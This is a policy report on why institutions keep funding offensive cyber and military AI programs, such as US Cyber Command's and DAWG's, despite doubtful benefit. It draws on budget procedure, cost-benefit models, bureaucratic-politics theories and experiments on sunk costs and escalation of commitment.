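# Why Institutions Keep Funding Offensive Cyber and Military AI Programs of Doubtful Benefit

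## What the programs are, how they are funded and how to judge their benefit

Offensive cyber programs give a state the means to disrupt, damage or manipulate an adversary's computer systems. Military AI programs put machine learning and autonomous software into weapons, planning and intelligence work. Governments have widely adopted both. The cyber-conflict researcher Smeets (2022) reported in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that more than 40 states had a publicly declared military cyber command. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect US forces.

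Some of these programs keep their funding, or get more, after their results disappoint or after they do harm. One explanation is organizational interest, which is an organization's interest in keeping or enlarging its budget, staff, mission and independence. A related explanation is career incentive, which is how a decision affects the promotion, standing or later employment of the person who makes it. The main alternative explanations are rivalry between states, honest uncertainty and real military value. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which publishes the most about its programs.

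### What the money buys

An offensive cyber operation affects someone else's system. *Offensive cyber operations* (Skingsley 2023), a Chatham House study of nine NATO states, gives as examples manipulating data, blocking access to it, and degrading or destroying the computer that holds it. The term excludes spying, which only observes, and defending one's own networks. Since 2018, US doctrine has been to operate continually against adversaries in cyberspace, not only in response to attacks. This approach, called persistent engagement, requires a standing force.

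Smeets sorts the needs of such a force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization, and ranks people highest. Besides hackers, the force needs linguists, lawyers, testers, analysts who know the target country, and "targeteers" who nominate targets and estimate collateral damage. An exploit is a way of using a flaw in software. The most famous kind, the zero-day, uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Smeets thinks people exaggerate its importance, since known flaws go unfixed for a long time; makers of industrial control systems take 150 days on average to issue a fix. Infrastructure includes the servers that control malicious code, databases that map target networks, and practice ranges. Fixes close flaws and targets replace their equipment, so a force has to keep spending to keep the access it has.

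For example, US Cyber Command, the military command that runs these operations, pays for cyber weapons, tools and infrastructure through a budget line called Cyber Operations Technology Support. *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, from the procurement database HigherGov, lists the fiscal year 2026 request as $903.0 million.

A military AI program pays for software, computing power and engineers, and often for the machines that carry the software. One example is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office for drones and autonomy. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) recounts that DAWG absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era effort to acquire thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. DAWG's staff work with companies to test drones and the software that coordinates them. The office received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026,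 and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new money would also cover procurement, operations, training and upkeep.

Much of the technology is dual-use AI, which serves both civilian and military purposes, or both defense and attack. Offensive cyber and military AI programs also overlap. For example, Cyber Command asked for $138 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before, according to Bordoloi (2026).

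### One year's money

Work on a year's budget typically starts more than two years before the fiscal year begins, which for fiscal year 2027 was October 1, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the steps. The Pentagon's policy office leads the writing of guidance on priorities. Each military department or agency then drafts a five-year funding plan, and an independent office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, reviews it. The comptroller turns the first year of the plan into a budget. The head of a department or agency can end a program by leaving it out of the plan, and the Secretary of Defense can order changes after the program review and again after the budget review. DAWG dates only from 2025, so its request cannot have gone through this whole cycle under that name.

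As part of the same process, the departments and agencies assess their own results while the money is being spent, so the first assessment of a program comes from the organization that runs it. The Secretary's staff then review these assessments and recommend changes.

In December the draft normally goes to the White House budget office, which can remove or reduce any line. The president then sends the budget to Congress, which doesn't have to follow it. In the fiscal 2027 budget, released on April 3, 2026, the president requested about $1.15 trillion in the base budget, the regular yearly request, and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a separate bill that can add large one-time sums and needs only a simple majority in the Senate. DAWG would get $1 billion from the base budget and $53.6 billion from reconciliation.

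Congress then acts twice on the base budget. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and approves programs but provides no money, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* explains. Either committee can restrict a program or refuse to authorize it, and either chamber can hold up the whole bill. In 2026 the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version when a motion to end debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not to any single program.

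The appropriations committees provide the money and can cut a program to zero, though the president can veto their bill. In November 2026 Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That included another $3 billion for DAWG's work, which the committee spread across the military services. If this is on top of the $1 billion in the base request, the total is about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted for that work.

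Because Congress seldom passes appropriations on time, the Pentagon has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap law or a shutdown, by CSIS's count. A stopgap continues funding at the previous year's level and, unless Congress writes in an exception, forbids new programs and higher production rates. The current stopgap expires on December 11, 2026. A Republican appropriator quoted in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) expects another one, lasting until February or March. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward passing a stopgap and the authorization act together (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

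Stopgap funding helps existing programs persist. A program that had regular funding last year continues for months without anyone deciding that it should, while a new program or a steep increase needs many people to approve it.

Reconciliation requires only a simple majority in each chamber, once the House and Senate have agreed on a budget resolution. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) openly says this route was chosen to keep Democrats from demanding nondefense spending in return. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, gave other reasons, according to Breaking Defense: the department has more time to commit reconciliation money, and the route suits one-time increases and technology that changes quickly.

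Members of the majority party are the main people who can block money sought through reconciliation. In July the House adopted a resolution with $60 billion for defense instead of $350 billion, and the Senate postponed its own vote. By November Thune called it an "open question" whether Senate Republicans had the votes for a large package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Democrats take over the House on January 3, 2027, and any later bill would need some of their votes. DAWG could lose the most, as it heads the list of accounts that would shrink without reconciliation in Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026).

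Congress also gets less detail about what it funds through reconciliation. About 70 percent of the reconciliation request would go to defense-wide accounts under the Secretary's office, and CSIS notes that the public budget documents contain little on what those accounts would fund. Legislators can still vote down the whole sum, but they have little information for singling out a weak program within it.

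### The ledger

A program's net benefit is its military and political gains for the country minus what the country loses by running it. The losses are the money spent, the defensive work forgone, and strategic harm such as leaked tools, retaliation, an arms race or weaker defense at home.

The benefits of these programs are the hardest part to assess. Officials in Skingsley's study valued cyber operations as a substitute for force because they can hurt an adversary without giving it the legal right to strike back in self-defense, and can send a message to a rival. Several governments also claim that the capability deters attacks. Skingsley doubts that anyone can measure any deterrent effect, because a state may hold back for other reasons, such as fear of collateral damage. Battlefield value is also hard to measure. In its 2026 posture statement, U.S. Cyber Command praised its staff for integrating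 cyber effects into Operation Absolute Resolve, the US operation in Venezuela. Those effects may well have been a military gain, but an outsider cannot know how the operation would have gone without them.

The funding is easier to see, but only in part. Cyber Command publishes only its unclassified budget books, and even the programs in them use shared equipment for offense and defense. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes the command's main architecture of access platform, tools, sensors and training systems as a single suite for both. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the offensive part costs by itself.

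Budgets do not show the defensive work that these programs displace. An engineer who is writing attack tools is not available to secure a power company. A government that keeps a software flaw secret to use it leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Smeets cites an estimate by the Columbia University scholar Jason Healey that around 2015 the US government was probably keeping dozens of these flaws, known as zero-days, each year, not hundreds or thousands. Skingsley adds that leaders who believe in deterrence may give less attention to resilience.

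Strategic harms often appear late, and they fall on people outside the program, such as diplomats, other commands and companies damaged by a leaked tool. The harm from an arms race is particularly hard to estimate because it depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of defending, and on what the rival would have built anyway. Officials sometimes consider such harms in advance. In 2011 the United States decided against cyber operations in Libya for fear of setting a precedent, which Skingsley cites as an example of restraint.

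Most of DAWG's costs and benefits are still unknown. In an interview with DefenseScoop (2026), Steven Whitney, a Pentagon general, cited drone warfare in Ukraine as the reason such systems are necessary. The same outlet found officials "tight-lipped" about what the group had achieved since 2025. A confident judgment either way needs evidence that is mostly not public, though this secrecy does not mean that the costs outweigh the benefits.

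### Money already spent

Even a complete account of a program's costs and benefits can mislead someone deciding whether to continue it if they count sunk costs. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no present decision can recover, and it should play no part in the choice. Let S be what is already spent, C the costs still to come and B the benefit still to come. Continuing leaves the country with B − C − S, and stopping leaves it with −S. The difference is B − C, which does not depend on S.

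In this invented example, a program has spent 80 and produced nothing of value so far. Finishing it will take another 20 in money and cause strategic harm valued at 40, for a total of 60. The table compares two possible values for the benefit still to come.

| | Benefit to come: 40 | Benefit to come: 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | 80 | 80 |
| Costs to come | 60 | 60 |
| Whole-life result if it continues | −100 | −70 |
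| Whole-life result if it stops now | −80 | −80 |
| Better choice | Stop | Continue |

With 70 of benefit to come, the program loses 70 over its whole life, and a historian could fairly call starting it a mistake. Continuing is still right, because stopping would lose 80. Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. An outside observer might well apply the term to this program even though the decision to continue is correct, so persistence alone does not prove bad judgment.

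The example also shows how an office can make a bad decision without a sunk-cost error. In the case with 40 of future benefit, the office in charge might count only the 20 in monetary costs, because the strategic costs fall on others. It would then calculate a net benefit of 20 and continue the program, while the country as a whole would lose 20.

Officials may also disagree about whether to stop because the future benefit is uncertain. If it could be either 40 or 70, continuing is worthwhile on average only when the chance of 70 is above two in three. An honest official who puts that chance at 60 percent would stop, while one who puts it at 75 percent would continue. Some strategic harm also can't be undone by stopping. Ending a program after its tool has leaked will not reverse the leak, so the figure of 40 should account only for the harm that continuing would add.

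In this report, stopping a program means ending its work and funding, not renaming it or moving it to another organization. Replicator lost its name when DAWG absorbed it, but the work continued.

### What must be shown before blaming incentives

Anyone who claims that organizational interest or career incentives kept a harmful program going must show that the people who decided to continue it knew of the harm at the time, not only that its record was poor. Test reports, audits and internal warnings dated before the decision are good evidence that they knew, but a later leak or failure is not. Secrecy makes this hard to establish from outside, since officials may have known of harms or successes that they could not publish.

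A particular person or committee must also have had the authority, the information and an occasion to stop the program. The Secretary of Defense at a program review meets this condition. Congress is a much weaker case when it passes a stopgap to keep the government open, or votes on one very large account with little detail about the programs in it.

Last, a real threat must not be the better explanation for the funding. If a rival was building the same capability, an official with no budget or career at stake might have made the same choice. It helps to know whether funding rose and fell with the threat, and whether officials compared the program with other ways of meeting it, including defense. Pointing to the rival does not settle the matter, because a program can be a poor response to a real threat.

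## Theories of why funding continues

Scholars have offered five main explanations for why governments keep funding programs of doubtful benefit. Officials may be protecting their organization, officers may prefer attack to defense, decision makers may be reluctant to give up on programs they started, organizations may be copying one another, or a rival state may leave the government little choice. More than one explanation can apply to the same program. The theories come from research on armies, ministries and companies, most of it decades older than today's military AI, so applying them to current programs takes some guesswork.

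### Organizational interest

The best-known account of organizational interest is *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. In Allison's Model I, the usual explanation, a government's actions are the choices of a single rational actor. In Model II, they are the output of large organizations following their routines. In Model III, they result from bargaining among officials who hold different posts and want different things.

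In Model II, an organization's leaders judge its health largely by its staff and funding, and each year they start from last year's budget and adjust it a little. Allison concluded that an organization will continue a project long after its costs exceed its benefits, because the organization has its own stake in the project. Leaders also watch their share of the total budget. Air Force leaders protested against the first Kennedy budget, which gave them about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of defense spending. Allison thought that career officials sincerely come to see their organization's health as vital to the nation.

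Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, narrowed the prediction with the idea of organizational essence, the dominant view inside an organization of what its missions and capabilities should be. People fight hardest for programs that fit this view and may neglect or trade away the rest. Cyber Command would therefore strongly defend its offensive cyber operations, while the Air Force might give up its own to save aircraft.

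Officials can also control what their superiors learn. Gelb and Halperin (1972), in *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, describe how CIA director Allen Dulles and his assistant, Richard Bissell, won President Kennedy's approval for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Citing the plan's sensitivity, they persuaded Kennedy to exclude most of the experts at the State Department and the CIA. They collected their papers after each presentation so that nobody could study them. They assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the invading Cuban refugees could fight on as guerrillas in the nearby mountains. But fewer than a third had any guerrilla training, and a nearly impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. There are good reasons to keep offensive cyber programs secret, but secrecy gives the people who run them the same opportunity to exclude critics.

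The economist William Niskanen built a formal model in which bureaucrats seek larger budgets. According to Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the model assumes that a bureaucrat's importance rises with the budget, and that the bureau knows the true cost of its work while the legislature knows only what the work is worth to it. The bureau therefore seeks the largest output the legislature would pay for and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

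For example, suppose a legislature values q units of output at 12q − q², and each unit really costs 8. Two units are worth 20 and cost 16, which gives the legislature its largest possible gain, 4. Four units are worth 32 and cost 32. If the bureau overstates the cost of every smaller package (claiming 21 for two units, say), the legislature will buy all four and gain nothing.

In this model, the legislature never pays more than it thinks the work is worth, so the model explains bloated programs more easily than harmful ones. A program can do net harm only if legislators overrate its benefits or overlook harm to others. Such mistakes are plausible for a secret program, but the model does not assume them.

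Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, admire Allison's book but think the models need substantial revision. They sort theories of policymaking by what each assumes about how many people decide, whether those people share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison was vague enough on these points that Models II and III can fall into the same category. Bendor and Hammond also ask why presidents would bargain with subordinates they can dismiss. Subordinates have leverage when they have allies in Congress or know things the president doesn't, but an attentive president can overcome much of it. Bendor and Hammond also defend routines, because the United States could hardly have found the missiles in Cuba or run the blockade without them.

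Officials can share a goal and still disagree about how to reach it, which matters when judging cyber and AI programs. A commander who defends a disappointing program may be protecting a budget or may honestly expect the program to work. Allison did not separate these cases clearly, and they look much the same from outside.

In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, Rhodes (1994) tested Model III where it should do well. The US Navy has three rival branches: aviators, submariners and surface sailors. The chief of naval operations comes from one of them and has great influence over what the Navy buys. If the theory is right, aircraft should get more money when an aviator is in charge. Rhodes examined the aircraft share of the Navy's procurement budget from fiscal 1956 through 1988, allowing for wartime and long-term trends, and found that the chief's branch made no significant difference. Shipbuilding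 and the makeup of the fleet did not fit the theory either.

The chiefs' own accounts were also unreliable. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, claimed to have corrected an overemphasis on aviation, but aircraft received 34.5 percent of procurement money under him and 35.5 percent under the previous three chiefs, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Rhodes found that ideas about naval warfare explained the fleet better than the branches' interests did.

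This is good evidence that a leader's background doesn't predict spending. But Rhodes measured only how the Navy divided its money among its branches, so these figures wouldn't show whether the Navy as a whole protected its budget or kept failing programs.

### Preference for offense

Some scholars argue that officers' interests favor attack in particular. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that military organizations try to reduce uncertainty. They face a lot of it because civilians may intervene, officers get few realistic chances to practice, and the enemy is another organization trying to destroy theirs, according to a summary of Posen's later work in Fay's *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine* (2016). Miller's *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation* (2005) describes related arguments by Scott Sagan, that an offensive doctrine lets officers choose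 the time and place of battle, and by Jack Snyder, that civilians are less likely to meddle with an elaborate offensive plan they don't understand.

*Militarism* (Van Evera, 2001) adds that militaries seek size, wealth and prestige as well as autonomy. They exaggerate the hostility of other states, the ease of conquest and the advantage of striking first to persuade civilians to pay for military force. Van Evera doesn't think they do this because they want war, but they sometimes come to believe their own exaggerations, an effect Van Evera calls "blowback."

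In principle, offensive cyber operations fit this theory well because they are technical and secret, so few civilians can second-guess them, and because the attacker chooses when to act. Yet early US cyber commanders were restrained about using them, which the theory does not predict.

Van Evera sees full-blown militarism in only two countries, Germany before the First World War and imperial Japan, with a possible mild case in the United States early in the Cold War. In a democracy, critics can usually challenge a military's exaggerations in public, but secrecy presumably makes this harder to do with cyber programs.

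Van Evera also rejects Alexis de Tocqueville's argument that officers want war because armies grow in wartime and growth brings promotions. He finds no evidence that militaries benefit from war as organizations or believe that they do, and in most countries officers have not clearly been more eager for war than civilians. Tocqueville's reasoning is plausible at each step, so the lack of evidence for its conclusion is a useful warning against inferring what people do from their incentives alone.

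In a reply to Posen and Snyder that Miller also summarizes, Elizabeth Kier argues that a defensive doctrine can bring as much autonomy, money and prestige as an offensive one, so these interests can't predict which doctrine officers will choose. In her account, domestic politics limits the options, and officers choose among them according to their military's culture. In France between the world wars, the Right wanted a professional army to guard against the Left, while the Left wanted a conscript army to guard against the Right. French officers did not believe that short-service conscripts could carry out an offensive, so they planned to defend. By the same reasoning, a cyber command could build a large staff and budget around defense.

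Miller tested these theories on twentieth-century US Army doctrine. Foreign threats explained many of the changes, particularly in the first half of the Cold War. Toward the end of the Cold War, Army leaders increasingly used doctrine to insulate themselves from shifts in defense policy. Miller argues that Kier's account fits the United States less well because the two American parties held similar views of the military's role. The Army's record suggests that real threats and organizational interests can both shape an institution, and that their relative influence can change over time.

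### Escalation of commitment

Organizational interest can keep a program alive even when everyone involved can see that it is failing. Theories of escalation deal more with people who find the failure hard to accept. Barry Staw helped start this research with a 1976 experiment on people who had to decide whether to put more money into a failing investment. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Staw and Jerry Ross looked for causes well beyond psychology. Wallis and Wallis, in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, describe four groups of causes that most researchers have used since then:

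- Project causes, such as the expected payoff, the costs still to come, the record so far and how close the work is to completion.
- Psychological causes, such as reluctance to admit an error.
- Social causes, such as how others see the person who backed the project, and pressures within the group.
- Organizational causes, such as slow communication and internal political resistance to change.

Psychologists disagree about why people keep investing in projects of doubtful benefit. According to self-justification theory, people invest more because stopping would mean admitting they were wrong. The main alternative is prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people take more risks when choosing between losses than when choosing between gains.

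In the hypothetical program from the first section, stopping brings a certain loss of 80, and continuing brings a loss of either 70 or 100. Someone who sees both options as losses may continue in the hope of losing only 70, even when the expected loss from continuing is more than 80.

Some of the project causes, such as having little left to spend, are not errors. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out a problem with much of the evidence for self-justification, and Wallis and Wallis endorse their objection. People who chose a course of action usually preferred it to the alternatives from the start, so they may stick with it because they still think it is the best option.

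### One official's calculation

Career incentives can produce the same behavior without any psychological error. In a simple model, an official continues a program if

aB − bC + k > 0

where B and C are again the country's benefit and cost still to come. The official personally receives a share a of the benefit, for example as credit that leads to promotion, and bears a share b of the cost, for example as blame. The last term, k, is the official's personal stake in the program's survival, whatever its results. It could be a large staff, a title or the prospect of a job with a contractor.

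In the version of the invented program with a benefit of 40 and a remaining cost of 60, the country loses 20 by continuing. If a is 0.10, b is 0.02 and k is 1, the official still gains 0.10 × 40 − 0.02 × 60 + 1 = 3.8. The table shows what happens when the incentives change.

| Incentives | Official's result | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.10, b = 0.02, k = 1 | 3.8 | Continue |
| No personal stake (k = 0) | 2.8 | Continue |
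| Share of benefit falls to 0.02 | 0.6 | Continue |
| Share of benefit falls to 0.02, and k = 0 | −0.4 | Stop |
| Share of cost rises to 0.10 | −1.0 | Stop |

In this example, removing the personal stake is not enough, because the official's share of the benefit is still five times their share of the cost. Stopping would become attractive only if the official bore more than 8.3 percent of the cost. That seems unlikely for some programs, because the official may have changed jobs by the time a strategic harm appears.

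Money already spent doesn't change a program's future benefits or remaining costs, but it can still give an official a reason to continue. If stopping means telling Congress that the money was wasted, that reason grows stronger as more is spent.

The incentives can also lead an official to stop a good program. If a program will bring a benefit of 70 and cost another 60, the country gains 10 by continuing it. An official who gets 2 percent of the benefit, bears 10 percent of the cost and has no other personal stake would lose 4.6 by continuing the program, and so would cancel it.

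The model has one decision maker, while a real program needs the support of a department, the White House and Congress. It assumes that the official knows B and C, although the hardest disputes are about those numbers, and an official's job may bias the estimates. It also omits professional duty and the responses of rivals. The biggest problem is that nobody can observe a, b and k directly. A large enough k would account for the survival of any program, so the model is only useful with separate evidence about what happened to the careers of people who continued programs and people who stopped them.

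### Imitation for legitimacy

Organizations may also keep a program because respectable organizations of their kind have one. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt structures society regards as modern and proper, whether or not they help with the work, because looking proper brings support and money. Leaders then have a reason to avoid close evaluation, which might show that the structures do little.

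In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three pressures that make organizations in the same field grow alike: demands from bodies they depend on, shared professional training, and a habit of copying others when goals are unclear or the technology is poorly understood. The third describes military AI fairly well, since a defense ministry that doesn't know what AI will do for it can still set up the same kind of office as its allies.

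If this explanation is right, a program can survive poor results because its existence matters more than its output. Leaders would respond to a bad review by giving the program a new strategy or name. States with very different enemies would also build similar programs.

The main competing view is international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz's argument that states copy successful rivals to survive. Miller's example is the US Army, which borrowed procedures and tactics from the French, the British, the Germans and the Russians in turn. Smeets counted more than 40 states with military cyber commands, and this spread fits both views. Telling them apart would require knowing what those commands can do, because a state copying for survival should fund the people and tools that make a command work, while a state copying for legitimacy could stop after announcing one.

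### State rivalry and hedging

A government with no internal failures can also fund a program that leaves it worse off. In the game below, two rival states each decide whether to build a weapon. Each cell lists State 1's result first and State 2's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

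State 1 does better by building whether State 2 restrains (4 instead of 3) or builds (2 instead of 1). State 2 faces the same payoffs, so both build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

US defense secretary Robert McNamara described something similar in a September 1967 speech about antiballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of a book by Halperin and Priscilla Clapp, recounts the speech. McNamara warned that if the United States built a heavy defense, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive missiles to cancel it. Each side could spend $4 billion or $400 billion, he said, and end up "relatively at the same point of balance."

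Whether such a program has a positive net benefit depends on what it is compared with. If its rival is building, a state that also builds is better off by 1 than if it held back, but worse off by 1 than if both had held back. A critic who calls the program harmful and an official who calls it necessary could therefore both be right.

Restraint is easier if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose each state restrains itself until it catches the other one building weapons, and then builds them every year from then on. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Restraint is the better choice if the state values next year's result at least 50 percent as much as this year's. If cheating takes two years to detect, that threshold rises to about 71 percent. Long detection times are a particular problem for cyber weapons, which have no silos that satellites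 can photograph.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If building alone brought only 2.5 instead of 4, each state would prefer to restrain as long as the other did, and the main danger would be that one state wrongly believed the other was building. Organizational interest could then combine with rivalry, because if Van Evera is right that militaries exaggerate the hostility of other states, a military could persuade its government to build when mutual restraint was possible. McNamara thought that a groundless fear of Soviet arms production had led the United States to buy many more weapons than it needed.

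Both sides in a contest can also end up spending more than the prize is worth. In the dollar auction, a game that Wallis and Wallis use in their research, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Someone who has bid 95 cents and is outbid at one dollar can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other bidder then stops. The other bidder can reason the same way, so the bids can keep rising.

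Hedging is another good reason to fund a program with little to show for it. Suppose a program costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 200 in a war that has a 6 percent chance of happening. The expected benefit is 12, so the program is worth funding, even though there is a 94 percent chance it will never be of use. A poor record in peacetime is weak evidence against such a program unless it shows that the program would fail in a war.

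The weakness of the rivalry explanation is that it treats a government as one actor with one purpose. At the end of his speech warning against a heavy missile defense, McNamara announced a light one against China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators called the same system the start of a large defense against the Soviet Union, and the early construction fit that description. The system is hard to explain as a response to a rival when the officials in charge disagreed about which rival it was for. Halperin and Clapp attribute it to the competing interests of the people involved.

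### What each explanation predicts

All five theories can explain why a program continues. They differ more in what they predict when circumstances change. These predictions are tendencies, and some follow only loosely from the theories.

| Explanation | When bad results arrive | When a rival slows down | When leaders change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational interest | Officials defend core programs and sacrifice others | Officials find a new threat or purpose for the program | Little changes unless the new leader takes on the organization |
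| Preference for offense | Officers ask for more offensive tools or more freedom to use them | Offensive programs continue, and officers stress other dangers | Little changes unless civilians intervene in doctrine |
| Escalation of commitment | The people who started the program put more into it | Little changes, though it may give them an excuse to stop | Funding is more likely to fall, because newcomers have less to justify |
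| Imitation for legitimacy | The program gets a new name or strategy and continues | Funding continues as long as respected peers keep their programs | Little changes unless the newcomer looks to different peers |
| Rivalry and hedging | The government repairs or replaces the program but still seeks the capability | Funding falls, perhaps after a delay to make sure the slowdown is real | Little changes if the threat is the same |

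Continued spending after bad results is the least useful test of these theories, since all of them allow for it. How spending changes when a rival slows down is a better test. Before the Berlin Wall fell, General Colin Powell had begun planning to shrink the US military by 25 percent without changing its structure or doctrine. According to Fay, military leaders resisted at first, then accepted the cut to avoid more fundamental changes. Rivalry would predict the smaller total as the Soviet threat faded, but organizational interest better explains why so little else changed.

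A change of leaders can be harder to interpret. Johnson's Sentinel missile defense was supposed to protect the US population from a Chinese attack. In March 1969 President Nixon kept missile defense but changed the reason for it, replacing Sentinel with Safeguard, which was to protect US missiles from a Soviet first strike. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* compares explanations based on the national interest, the bureaucracy, the arms industry and domestic politics, and concludes that each president's domestic political needs decided the official reason. None of the five explanations in the table covers that motive well, and in a budget record it could easily look like any of them.

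## Experiments on sunk costs and on leaders who quit

Experiments can separate some motives that look alike in a budget record. Researchers give two groups the same failing project with one fact changed, then compare how much each group spends. The evidence that people put more into a project because of what they have already spent is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. Researchers have found more consistent evidence that other people think well of a decision maker who persists.

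### Responsibility for a failing investment

In Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 business students played the financial head of a company with falling income. The company could put extra development money into either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Some students chose the division themselves and wrote a short justification, while others learned that another executive had chosen it. Everyone then saw five years of results. For half the students, the chosen division had kept losing money while the other had become profitable. The rest saw the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

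Students whose own choice of division had failed gave that division far more money than students who had inherited the failing choice. Both groups faced the same losses, so the money already spent cannot explain the difference. Staw's explanation was that the students were trying to justify their earlier decision. But, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues objected, people who made the first choice may simply still prefer it, and the case gave the students too little information to work out which division would earn more. So giving the failing division more money was not clearly a mistake.

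Later researchers studied why people spend more on a project when they were responsible for the first decision to fund it. In two experiments, Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that these people judged new information in a way that favored investing again, which explained part of the extra spending. A similar bias could matter a great deal in the Pentagon, where the departments that run programs also write the first assessments of them.

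Staw's result has been hard to reproduce. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the task with 365 Polish speakers, most of them aged 26 or younger, and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising division. The sample gave the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly small effect (d = 0.26, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers). However, the researchers left out the original's written justification, which may help commit people to a decision, and did not check whether participants were paying attention.

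Other attempts had mixed results. Białek and colleagues cite one team that found escalation in simulated management decisions, another that found none in marketing decisions, and a third that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) followed a plan registered in advance and found partial support for Staw. But Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012 and found strong evidence that people persist more after spending more money or time. Journals tend to favor positive results, so their review may overstate the effect.

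### Officials and officers playing for money

In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon (2015) tested people much closer to real military programs and had them risk real money. The main group was 77 senior civil servants and military officers attending an executive program at the Harvard Kennedy School. Most of the officers were at the level of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and some were candidates for promotion to general or admiral. Renshon compared them with 64 adults from the Boston area of similar age, sex and education.

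Renshon first randomly assigned each person to write a short essay about losing status in the eyes of their colleagues, gaining status, or a typical day at work. They then played the "Island Game," in which each player started with half of an island and 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each. On every turn, the player could stop and keep the remaining money, or send up to 15 soldiers to take more land. Capturing the whole island paid $200. Renshon set up the game so that players lost ground in every round, and nobody won the prize. He measured escalation by how much a player spent before stopping.

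Spending all $10 makes sense for someone who thinks the chance of winning $200 is above 5 percent. So spending in the first few turns may have been reasonable, but this belief became harder to hold as the player kept losing land.

People who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Powerful and less powerful people spent about the same after writing about a typical day, but after writing about losing status, the less powerful spent considerably more than the powerful. Renshon measured power by membership in the Harvard program, by how many people someone had supervised, and by how powerful they felt in daily life. The results were clear for the last two measures but weaker for the simple comparison between the Harvard group and the Boston residents. The statistical significance of that comparison depended partly on how Renshon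 treated a few people who played for as many as 63 rounds.

The finding about power needs a replication because the experiment split only 141 people among three essays. If it holds up, an insecure official, such as the head of a small office that a larger office may absorb, would be the most likely to keep putting money into a failing program, while a secure general would find it easier to stop.

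In the same sessions, a separate treatment tested sunk costs directly and had no overall effect. Renshon thinks other parts of the instructions probably overshadowed it. Even so, this experiment with senior officials provides evidence about fear of losing status, but none that past spending itself made them continue.

### Politicians and citizens

Program managers can recommend that a program continue, but legislators vote on the money. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave a sunk-cost problem to 382 elected politicians (254 in Belgium, 75 in Canada and 53 in Israel). The politicians answered on tablets and laptops during face-to-face interviews, and 4,415 citizens of the same countries answered online.

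Participants voted for or against extending a government loan program. In the scenario they read, the government put $500 million into loans for small businesses five years ago and expected to get all of it back. It is now $50 million or $200 million short, depending on the version. The department in charge wants another $100 million for one more year, and its officials project that this will recover both the shortfall and the new money. The full wording is in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

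Overall, 84 percent of politicians voted for it, compared with 71 percent of citizens. The figures were 85 and 69 percent in Belgium, 75 and 60 in Canada, and 90 and 84 in Israel. Politicians are older on average than other citizens and more of them are men, but in all three countries they were still more favorable than citizens of the same sex and a similar age.

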